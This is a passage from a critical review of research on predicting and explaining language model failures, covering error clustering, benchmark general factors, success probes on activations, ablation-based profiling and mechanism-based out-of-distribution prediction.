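The comparison shows that similar models have similar weaknesses. It doesn't show that FailureScope's clusters are better than grouping questions by benchmark, subject or skill, because all three predictors use the same clusters. To test that, Saban would have to make the same predictions with those other groupings.

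Scores also vary widely around the average. The version with five similar models scored between 0.947 and 1.000 for each of the six models that attempted every question, but only 0.51 for Yi-34B, which is about as good as guessing. The four filter models are easy to predict partly because of the filter, which removed every question that all four passed. All four failed 836 of the 1,253 remaining questions, so on two thirds of the questions each model's result is the same as the other three's.

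### Difficulty can make models fail together

Two models can often fail the same questions simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions on a test are hard, and each model fails 90% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones, so each fails half the test. If only difficulty connects their errors, both models fail 81% of the hard questions and 1% of the easy ones, or 41% of the test. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail the same question only 25% of the time.

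Difficulty can also produce clusters. Here are three invented questions and three invented models:

| Question about | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in a word | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Tax law | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Negation | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The same models fail the questions about letters and tax law, so the two questions would end up in the same cluster, but they might be equally hard for different reasons. The negation question is more informative, because a single scale of difficulty can't explain why the strongest model is the only one to fail it.

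With 18 models ranked from weakest to strongest, difficulty alone could produce 19 patterns of passes and failures, from all models passing to all models failing. Finding 25 clusters is therefore not much evidence of 25 separate weaknesses.

Saban tested whether the clusters could be an accident of each model's overall pass rate. Saban shuffled each model's passes and failures among the questions 1,000 times, and each time the clusters fitted the shuffled data much worse than the real data. But shuffling also removes the differences in difficulty between questions, so clusters that captured only difficulty would also fail to fit the shuffled data.

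### A few general factors behind most scores

Research on whole benchmarks suggests that a general factor accounts for much of the variation in models' scores. A factor is a single number for each model, chosen to fit its scores on many benchmarks as closely as possible. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) needed three factors, roughly corresponding to comprehension, reasoning and predicting text.

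Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a more varied collection of benchmarks and finds that the main factor captures a smaller share of the variation, about half. Subject categories still matter a little. Epoch AI found that the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models was 0.79 when both were in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 when they were in different ones.

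A strong general factor doesn't imply a single mechanism. Epoch AI suggests that models might have one underlying ability that improves everything, or that developers might work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want all of them. Either explanation would produce much the same scores. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for separate abilities in a second, weaker factor, which is high for several Claude models that do well on agent tasks but less well on vision and advanced mathematics. Krakauer adds that models train on overlapping text from the internet, which could make their scores rise together without any shared mechanism.

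The choice of models also affects how much variation the main factor explains. Later models do better than early ones on almost everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations between benchmark scores. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's main factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from late 2024 and 2025. The later figure comes from only four models, so the drop is suggestive at best.

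These results also concern scores averaged over hundreds of questions, which hide most of what is specific to each question. Two models with the same mathematics score could miss quite different problems. A general factor in benchmark scores therefore makes it plausible that difficulty explains FailureScope's clusters, but doesn't prove it.

A better way to look for specific weaknesses would be to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, predict every pass and failure from those two numbers, and cluster only the results that differ from the predictions. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one general factor fitted the scores well, but scores on groups of questions with related content, such as mathematics questions from different benchmarks, were still correlated after the researchers accounted for that factor. Saban reports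 no such correction. The demand scales could help because they rate a question's difficulty in several respects without using any model's results.

### Patterns that difficulty can't explain

Some of FailureScope's results don't fit a single scale of ability. In a cluster of questions about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96%, while the much older Llama 2 7B failed 52% and Llama 3 70B failed 7%.

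The most likely explanation is a scoring fault. All four filter models failed the same 356 of 500 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and the same 453 of 500 from MBPP, a test of basic programming. Krakauer estimates that the best MMLU scores are levelling off near 94%, so it is hard to believe that four capable models all missed 71% of a sample. Saban's scoring program may not have recognized the format of these models' answers. The leaderboard models were scored by a different system, which would explain why some of them did much better.

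Such a fault would affect most of the data, because MMLU and MBPP account for 809 of the 836 questions that all four models failed. It could also explain why Saban found clusters that combine general knowledge with code.

Missing results make these clusters even harder to interpret. The leaderboard has no results for MBPP, so 12 of the 18 entries for each MBPP question are filled in with averages. On the 453 MBPP questions that all four filter models failed, only the results of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini can vary, so there are at most four patterns of results. Any finer grouping of these questions must come from their text. Filling the gaps with zeros instead of averages also reduced the number of clusters from 25 to 10.

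Saban applied the same method to 363 conversations with complete results from five models. The largest cluster contained 162 mostly long conversations that every model failed, which again could just mean that they were hard. In a second cluster, with 21 conversations, GPT-5.4 failed 99% of the time and the other models never failed. Saban suspects that the testing software caused this. In a third cluster, the GPT and Claude models failed about 90% of the time while DeepSeek-v3.2 always passed. This pattern could reveal a specific weakness, but the cluster contains only ten conversations, and Saban treats the idea as a hypothesis.

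Models also tend to give the same wrong answer, which difficulty alone wouldn't predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models regardless of which company made them.

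Models may fail the same questions because of a shared mechanism, a tempting wrong option, the same misconception in their training data, or mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that know the right answer will both give it and be marked wrong. These mistakes would make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors. If a key for 100 questions has five mistakes, they could account for half of a strong model's ten apparent errors, but at most an eighth of a weak model's 40. Such mistakes occur in difficult benchmarks. Experts audited six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes.

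The overlap in models' errors remains when probes read the models' activations. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports that errors made by probes on two models' activations were at least as correlated (0.28) as errors in the models' written answers (0.25).

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

A more direct approach is to compare what one model does on different inputs. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that much of what a language model learns consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. To find these skills, they grouped the model's predictions by gradient.

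A gradient contains one number for every weight in the model, which measures how much the error on a particular prediction would change if that weight changed slightly. If two predictions rely on the same part of the model, their gradients should be large for the same weights and point in similar directions.

Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a 19-million-parameter model had predicted correctly with at least 90% confidence, leaving out those it could have copied from earlier in the text. They then calculated the gradient for each token, scaled the gradients to the same length, measured the angle between every pair, and clustered the tokens into 400 groups.

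Many groups made sense. One contained the next number in various sequences, so the correct tokens differed but the rule was the same. Most groups involved a single token, usually in contexts where it was right for the same reason. For example, one group in a model trained on children's stories consisted of commas after phrases such as "One day".

The researchers also tried the method on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different subtasks, but the group sizes didn't match the subtasks' true frequencies. The method assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which Michaud and colleagues consider unrealistic for ordinary language. It also doesn't involve changing the model to test whether the predictions in a group depend on the same weights.

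The method's main limitation for studying failures is that it grouped only successes. Michaud and colleagues chose confident, correct predictions partly because a model can't use a mechanism it doesn't have. Two wrong answers could have similar gradients because the same component caused both, or because the same change in the weights would make both right. The second kind of similarity would help a developer plan more training, but it wouldn't show what went wrong.

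A newer method groups predictions by how they respond to changes throughout the model. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) made many small random changes to the weights of Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model. For each of 780,000 tokens, they measured how closely each attention head's behavior varied with the error on that token. They found 510 clusters of tokens with similar profiles across the heads.

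The clusters can separate different uses of the same character. For example, a period that ends a sentence after a variable is in one cluster and a decimal point is in another, although ordinary text vectors might also separate them. Half of the clusters matched an SAE feature from Pythia-70M, a model with five times as many parameters. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

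This method could miss the distinctions that a model has failed to learn. According to the theory that Gordon and colleagues use, a model separates two kinds of text only if it has learned to respond to the difference between them. If a model has no mechanism for working out the last letter of a state's name, questions that depend on that letter may not form a cluster.

### Removing the weights behind an ability

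*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) starts from ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, recalling facts and reasoning about time, and looks for the weights that each one needs. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Ten experts who saw a sample of the questions picked the intended ability 92% of the time.

The researchers then estimated the importance of each weight for an ability by multiplying the weight by its gradient on that ability's questions and ignoring the sign. They set the most important 1.024% of the weights in the model's MLPs to zero and ran the damaged model on ten ordinary benchmarks. Repeating this for every ability gave them ten damaged versions of the same model. The effect on a benchmark is

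impact = (original accuracy − damaged accuracy) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A score of 1 means the damaged model performs no better than guessing, and a negative score means the damage improved its performance. The table gives some of the published scores for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, LogiQA tests logical reasoning, and HumanEval tests programming.

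| Ability whose weights were removed | GSM8K | LogiQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.227 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Reasoning about time | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.243 |
| Recalling facts | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.266 |
| Relationships between people or things | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.328 |

Kim, Shim and colleagues found that removing the weights for recalling facts hurt performance on school mathematics more than removing those for quantitative reasoning. On LogiQA, the weights for reasoning about time mattered more than those for deduction. They conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to which ones.

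The results could also mean that the removed weights don't correspond well to the abilities. One check would be to see whether removing the "quantitative" weights damages the quantitative questions more than the other nine sets. Another would be to remove the same number of weights at random, or weights that matter for all ten abilities. The paper doesn't seem to report either check, so it is hard to tell whether GSM8K needs factual recall or is just sensitive to damage. For example, one damaged model was asked how long someone walks in total if she walks for five minutes in each of 40 working hours. It wrote fluently but answered 12,000 minutes instead of 200. It could have lost a specific ability or become less accurate in general.

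Some of the published scores don't follow from the formula either. Removing the weights for recalling details from a passage lowered accuracy on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing scores zero on this test, so the formula gives an impact score of about 0.33, but the published score is 0.088. The negative scores are too small to support the claim that irrelevant abilities can hurt performance. The score of −0.010 for LogiQA corresponds to an improvement of less than one percentage point.

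Kim, Shim and colleagues found broadly similar profiles in three models, with an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. But quite different profiles can score this high. A benchmark that relied equally on all ten abilities and one that relied equally on only five of them would have a similarity of about 0.69.

Benchmark Profiling measures whole benchmarks, so it can't yet show which questions depend on the same weights. But its ten damaged models could replace the 18 different models in a table like FailureScope's. If removing one set of weights changed the answers to two questions from right to wrong, but removing other sets didn't, the intervention would provide evidence that the questions share a mechanism. The researchers would still have to compare questions of similar difficulty, because hard questions probably go wrong first after any damage.

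Grouping questions by which ablations make the model fail them would only cover questions the undamaged model gets right. To group its failures by cause, researchers would need a set of ablations that each repair some wrong answers, as switching off late attention did for negation. If an ablation corrected the answers to several questions without breaking a similar number of right answers, those questions would belong together.

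## Can internal activity predict a failure before the model answers?

Finding an ablation that repairs a failure is slow. For a developer who only wants a warning, the activations at the end of the prompt may contain enough information to predict whether the answer will be right. Researchers test this by training success probes, which make that prediction from the activations before the model writes anything.

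### Training a success probe

The researchers give a model many questions with known answers, record its activations at the end of each prompt, then let it answer and mark the answer right or wrong. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use a simple probe. They average the activation vectors for the questions the model got right and for those it got wrong, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction. A new question's score is how far its activation vector lies along that direction, measured from the midpoint between the averages.

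Suppose each vector had only two numbers. If the average is (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for incorrect ones, the direction is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question at (2.5, 4) lies 0.5 past the midpoint on the "correct" side, so the probe predicts success. The second number has no effect because it is the same in both averages.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared this probe with a predictor that used only an embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model. On the kind of trivia questions used for training, the text predictor did better for five of the six models tested (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B), but the probe did better on other sets of factual questions. A high AUROC on familiar kinds of questions therefore doesn't show that the activations add predictive information beyond the question's text.

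### Mathematics and code

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained success probes on seven open models. Five were Qwen2.5 models, three of them general or mathematical and two for coding. The others were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The mathematics questions came from GSM8K, MATH and the American competitions AMC and AIME, and the programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

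For each model and dataset, the researchers tried every layer and several tokens at the end of the prompt, chose the layer and token that worked best on validation questions, and tested that choice once on new questions. Success meant that the most common of five answers was right in most of the mathematics tests, and that at least one of five programs was correct in coding.

They also trained two predictors that never see the activations. One uses only the number of words in the question. The other uses word frequencies, giving more weight to words that are rare in other questions. On the 5,000 MATH test questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for word frequencies and 0.68 for length. On code, word frequencies came closer:

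| Model | Activations | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

With 341 test problems, the scores in the first two columns have a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the gaps between the two columns are weak evidence. For the DeepSeek model, counting words did slightly better than reading the activations.

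*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a probe on Qwen3-4B with 444 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. The probe still reached 0.84 after Di Cicco removed everything in the activations that varied linearly with prompt length. The results above weaken this otherwise impressive finding, because Di Cicco compared the probe only with prompt length, which was much the weaker of the two text predictors in the coding results.

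Success probes can save money even if a text predictor would do nearly as well. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes' forecasts to send each MATH question to one of five models or effort settings. This answered 92.1% of the questions correctly for $12.56, while running GPT-OSS at high effort on every question answered 92.0% correctly for $40. Most of the saving is possible without a probe, though, because running it at medium effort on every question answered 91.4% correctly for $11.78.

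### Hard for students or hard for the model

The AMC questions come with difficulty scores estimated from secondary-school students' results, so Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one probe to predict this difficulty and another to predict how often the model answers correctly. The table gives rank correlations between the predicted and true orders.

| Predicted quantity | Predictor | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
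|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty | Word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate | Activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate | Word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

It seems odd that a model's activations predict students' difficulties better than its own. Part of the reason may be that the measurements are coarse. The researchers estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from five attempts, which allow only six possible values, and at high effort most questions probably share the highest value, which leaves little ranking to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen models made 50 attempts at each question and their correlations were still only 0.64.

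At every effort level, the probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did, even though it was the less accurate probe. GPT-OSS also wrote longer solutions to questions that students find hard, including ones well within its ability, so a long solution isn't a reliable sign of failure.

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode a model-specific notion of difficulty. Their comparison shows that this notion differs from human difficulty, but it doesn't show that it is specific to each model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's results from another model's activations. In mathematics, the other model's activations worked about as well as the model's own, and sometimes better. On factual questions, a model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage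 when the test was limited to questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage for self-prediction across five model families. So in mathematics, the probes may mostly detect what is hard for language models in general.

### When the model reasons for longer

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that success probes get worse as a model reasons for longer. As GPT-OSS's reasoning effort rose from low to high, the AUROC of its mathematics probes fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%.

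These two changes don't describe the same questions. The accuracy figures are for MATH alone, while the AUROC is an average over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, with equal weight on each. The separate results look quite different:

| Test | Questions | Accuracy, low → high | Activations, low → high | Word frequencies, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% → 92.0% | 0.848 → 0.855 | 0.771 → 0.783 |
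| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% → 94.4% | 0.767 → 0.680 | 0.670 → 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% → 93.3% | 0.731 → 0.375 | 0.602 → 0.339 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 60.3% → 83.7% | 0.793 → 0.691 | 0.692 → 0.625 |

On MATH, the probe didn't get worse. About four fifths of the drop in the average comes from AIME 2025, where GPT-OSS failed only two of the 30 questions at high effort, so AUROC depends entirely on where those two questions rank. AMC is much better evidence of a real decline, because it has nearly 3,000 test questions and the AUROC fell at each step up in effort.

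The partial recovery with non-linear probes is even less certain. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the average AUROC at high effort from 0.64 to 0.76. But the whole improvement comes from AIME 2025, where the AUROC rose from 0.375 to 0.858 on the same two failures. The network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K. On AMC, the two probes have identical published scores at all three effort levels, which looks like a copying error.

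There is still good reason to expect a decline, because every attempt at a question starts from the same activations. A probe that reads them before the first word can at best estimate the model's chance of success. It can't predict a mistake 3,000 tokens later in one attempt but not in another.

Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions in one half of a test correctly and 45% in the other half. A forecaster who knows both rates exactly has an AUROC of 0.80. If longer reasoning raises the second rate to 90%, overall accuracy rises from 70% to 92.5%, but the forecaster's AUROC falls to 0.59. The forecaster still knows both rates exactly, but the remaining failures are mostly due to chance. Something similar may have happened on AMC, where the word-frequency predictor also got worse.

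Chance has less time to affect the outcome when solutions are short. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) limited solutions to 512 tokens and balanced the data so that guessing would score 50%. Their probes predicted the outcome correctly 60% to 76% of the time before the model wrote its first word. In two of six combinations of model and dataset, reading later parts of the solution did not significantly improve the predictions.

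Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a larger difference for a reasoning model. The AUROC for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 0.69 after the first step of a solution to 0.85 at the end, while for Qwen2.5-3B, which isn't a reasoning model, it rose from 0.79 to 0.80. This would fit with more of the outcome being decided during long reasoning, though one reasoning model is limited evidence. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) divided long solutions into passages that each end in an intermediate answer. Predictions of whether that answer would be right improved mainly in the first and last tenths of a passage.

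David (2025) reports in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* that success is highly predictable after only a few tokens of reasoning. David attributes a drop in accuracy on harder questions to selection, because hard questions make up a larger share of the long solutions. Comparing long and short solutions therefore also means comparing hard and easy questions.

A researcher can tell a hard question from a bad attempt by comparing two attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe read the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, in attempts that hadn't yet stated an answer. Across different questions, the probe predicted success about as well as a combination of the model's confidence in the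 words it generated and simple facts about the question. But when one attempt was right and the other wrong, the probe gave the right one a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so the activations contained some information about the particular attempt. Much of that information was also in the text, since a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well.

### GPT-2 and the keys

A success probe's forecast is hard to interpret because it combines thousands of numbers. SAE features have labels, so they might show what the failures have in common. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that separate GPT-2 small's failures from its successes on 300 prompts of the kind Munigety used ("Tom gave a drink to").

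GPT-2 answered 79.7% of the 300 prompts correctly. Of the 24,576 features in layer 8, the one that best separated the 61 failures from the successes was labeled "cryptographic keys". Its activation averaged 10.3 on failures and 0.2 on successes. It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 failed 42 of the 45 prompts with that object and 19 of the other 255.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi switched the feature off to test the obvious explanation, that it confuses house keys with encryption keys and disrupts the rest of the computation. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one answer.

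They then repeated the analysis with five random seeds, which changed the sample of prompts but not the SAE. The failures recurred every time, with GPT-2 failing on between 75% and 93% of the "keys" prompts in each run. The "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first in only one run, and three other features ranked first in the other four. The top ten features in the original run were nearly tied, so a slightly different sample could easily reorder them. Because the SAE stayed the same, this change in ranking is a separate problem from the instability of SAE training.

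The features didn't improve the forecasts either. A predictor using the best 100 features had an AUROC of 0.927, and one using the raw activations had 0.929. The top feature alone reached 0.839, barely better than the 0.838 from checking whether the same prompts contain the word "keys".

The failure may not involve confusion about names. People often write phrases like "the keys to the car", so after "Tom gave the keys to", GPT-2 might well continue with "the". The scoring would count this as a failure because the next word has to be the right name. A list of the words GPT-2 produced would show whether this happened.

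### Robots that fail partway through

Robot models offer a useful comparison because their failures develop over time, and a warning helps only while the robot can still recover. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They ran it 500 times in simulation on ten household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove, and it succeeded 51.6% of the time.

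Their predictors use average activations over the latest 40 steps, so they forecast failure during a run, not before it. On 95 runs held back for testing, the AUROC was 0.81 with SAE features and 0.80 with raw activations. Some of those forecasts came too late to help. To locate the point of no return, the researchers restored saved states of the simulator and ran the robot on from each one four times. They defined this point as the moment after which none of these attempts succeeded. For forecasts made before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 with SAE features and 0.65 with raw activations, a difference well within the margin of error.

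A developer also has to choose how confident a forecast must be before it sets off an alarm:

| Forecast that triggers an alarm | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught in time | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of failure | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Rogers and colleagues compare their predictors with always guessing the more common outcome, but not with a prediction based on the task. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% on the moka pots to 80% on putting a book in a desk organizer. Given these published rates, knowing only the task would give an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 500 runs, almost the same as the SAE predictor's before the point of no return. The activations may still provide information beyond the task label, but testing this would require comparing runs of the same task.

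The features have the same problem. For three of the five features most strongly associated with failure, the 30 runs with the highest activations all came from a single task, apparently the moka pots task, which the robot failed 88% of the time anyway. Feature 480 is more interesting because it was high in runs from four tasks, and 29 of its top 30 runs failed. In the recordings, it was often active when the robot had stalled near an object. A stall is a good reason to expect failure, but something else caused the stall. Rogers and colleagues call such features markers of an outcome, not causes.

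### From a forecast to a cause

If a success probe detected the cause of a failure, changing the activations along the probe's direction should repair some wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. The 3B probe distinguished right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but moving the activations away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in either model. Averaging the activations with those from a correct solution reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero. This second test is too crude to show much, because combining activations from two different texts could disrupt the model whatever had caused the error.

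The probe wasn't much help in choosing between solutions either. When the 3B model made 12 attempts at each problem, at least one was right 88% of the time. Taking the most common answer got 75% right, and taking the attempt the probe rated best got 62%. A probe can get a high AUROC by recognizing hard problems, but that doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same problem.

A success probe also can't sort failures by mechanism, because it gives only one score, and questions that are hard for different reasons can get the same score. The probe could still help researchers decide where to look for causes. If it predicts failure on questions where a strong text predictor predicts success, the activations may contain information that the text predictor missed, and researchers could try ablations on those questions first.

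## Can a known mechanism predict failures on new kinds of input?

Researchers train a success probe on questions that a model has already answered, and the signs it relies on may disappear when the questions change. Topic averages provide little information about an unfamiliar kind of question. Demand ratings remain more accurate on unfamiliar tasks, but they describe the question, not how the model handles it. A known mechanism might provide that information. If researchers know which steps a model follows when it answers a kind of question correctly, they can check whether it follows the same steps when the question looks different.

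### Checking for the usual steps

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct. One of their five tasks uses sentences like those in the GPT-2 experiments, such as "Mary and Tom were working at the school. Tom decided to give a book to". The model first computes whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in that position.

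To find where the model stores this position, Huang and colleagues used pairs of questions that it had answered correctly. They combined the activations from the two questions:

new activation = question A's activation outside a small subspace + question B's activation inside it

They adjusted the subspace until the model chose, from question A's names, the one in question B's position. This worked best in layers 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name.

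With the subspace fixed, the researchers use a method they call counterfactual simulation to predict whether the model's answer to a new question is right. Suppose the new question is the one about Mary and Tom, where the position is "first". The researchers copy the contents of the subspace into an old question, such as "Anna and Paul were working at the office. Anna decided to give a pen to", which the model normally completes with "Paul". If the copied activations encode "first", the model should now output "Anna". The researchers repeat this with many old questions, and the score is the share for which the model outputs the expected name, so 18 out of 20 gives a score of 0.9. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the position in its usual way, so its answer to the new question is less likely to be right.

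Their other method, value probing, takes less work because it needs no copying and no examples of wrong answers. A linear classifier learns to read "first" or "second" from the same subspace, and its confidence is the forecast. If it gives "first" 98%, the model has probably computed a clear position, but at 55% the activations lie near the boundary between the two values and the answer is doubtful. The method only checks that the value is clear, so a model that confidently computed the wrong position would pass.

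Huang and colleagues then changed the questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. Using Chinese names, for example, lowered Llama's accuracy on the name task from 98% to 83%. The other tasks were to decide whether a price falls within a range, name the country a city is in, answer MMLU questions, and obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC on the original questions and on one changed version of each task.

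| Task and change | Model's confidence in its answer | Success probe, end of prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, written in Chinese | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Prices, other currency symbol | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Cities, misleading examples | 0.796 → 0.693 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.603 → 0.652 | 0.908 → 0.931 |
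| MMLU, distracting extra option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.774 → 0.649 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. But value probing averaged only 0.75 across all ten, barely above the 0.72 for the model's own confidence.

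The city task tests the methods on increasingly misleading questions. Each prompt gave two example cities from a single country, then asked about a city in another country. Llama got 89% right when the examples came from Vietnam and 72% when they came from Suriname. The AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.69, while the AUROC of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

Comparing the same kind of success probe in different places is a fairer test of whether the activations' causal role matters. This isn't possible for MMLU and Harry Potter, because the subspace that Huang and colleagues identified is itself at the end of the prompt. On the other three tasks, a probe on the causally tested activations did only slightly better than one at the end of the prompt for the original questions (averaging 0.92 versus 0.89), but clearly better for the changed questions (0.81 versus 0.70).

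However, Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. They suggest the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### What counterfactual simulation needs to know

Unlike a probe, counterfactual simulation needs the model's answer, so it can't warn of a failure before the model responds. It also has to run the model again for every old question, and it works better when the form of a right answer is known. On the price task with another currency symbol, it scored 0.856 when the researchers extracted "yes" or "no" from the output. When they used the output token probabilities instead, it scored 0.624, about the same as the ordinary probe.

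On the name task, the position that the copied activations should produce can come from either the question or the model's answer. Taking it from the question requires knowing the right answer, and anyone who knows that can check the model's response directly. Using the model's answer removes that requirement, but the method would then miss a failure in which the model computed the wrong position and followed it consistently.

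The method would be most useful where nobody has the answers yet. A short program can solve the name and price tasks, so it could predict every failure on them without looking inside the model. On MMLU, which is more realistic, the method did only slightly better than the model's confidence (0.81 against 0.77 with the extra option). Huang and colleagues tested the mechanism that selects an MMLU option by its position. This mechanism is the same for questions about law and algebra, so examining it can't show whether the model handled the law or the algebra properly.

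All of these changes also keep the task the same. The results support using a known mechanism when a familiar task appears in a new language or format, but a developer can't use them to predict how a model will do on a task that nobody has studied. Because the mechanism comes from questions the model got right, a low score shows only that the usual steps seem to be missing, not what happened instead.

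### Can a sign predict a failure without causing it?

Huang and colleagues argue that only activations the model uses can be reliable signs of its behavior. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) reach a different view in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using models small enough that researchers can train hundreds of them.

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, with one to three layers each, to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Every label in the training data fitted two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the nesting rule, each closing parenthesis must also match an earlier opening one. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(((", but "))((" is true under the counting rule and false under the nesting rule. They kept strings on which the rules disagree out of the training data and used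 them as the out-of-distribution test.

All 270 models got at least 99% of familiar strings right, so they would have scored about the same on an ordinary benchmark. On unfamiliar strings, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 relied on whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis, a shortcut that none of them used on familiar strings.

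Li and colleagues looked for a sign of the nesting rule in how the models handled familiar strings. In "())(", the third symbol closes a parenthesis that nobody opened, which breaks the nesting rule. Some attention heads, reading from the end of the string, separated positions like this one from the rest. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. About a third of the models that rejected most of the unfamiliar strings had no such head.

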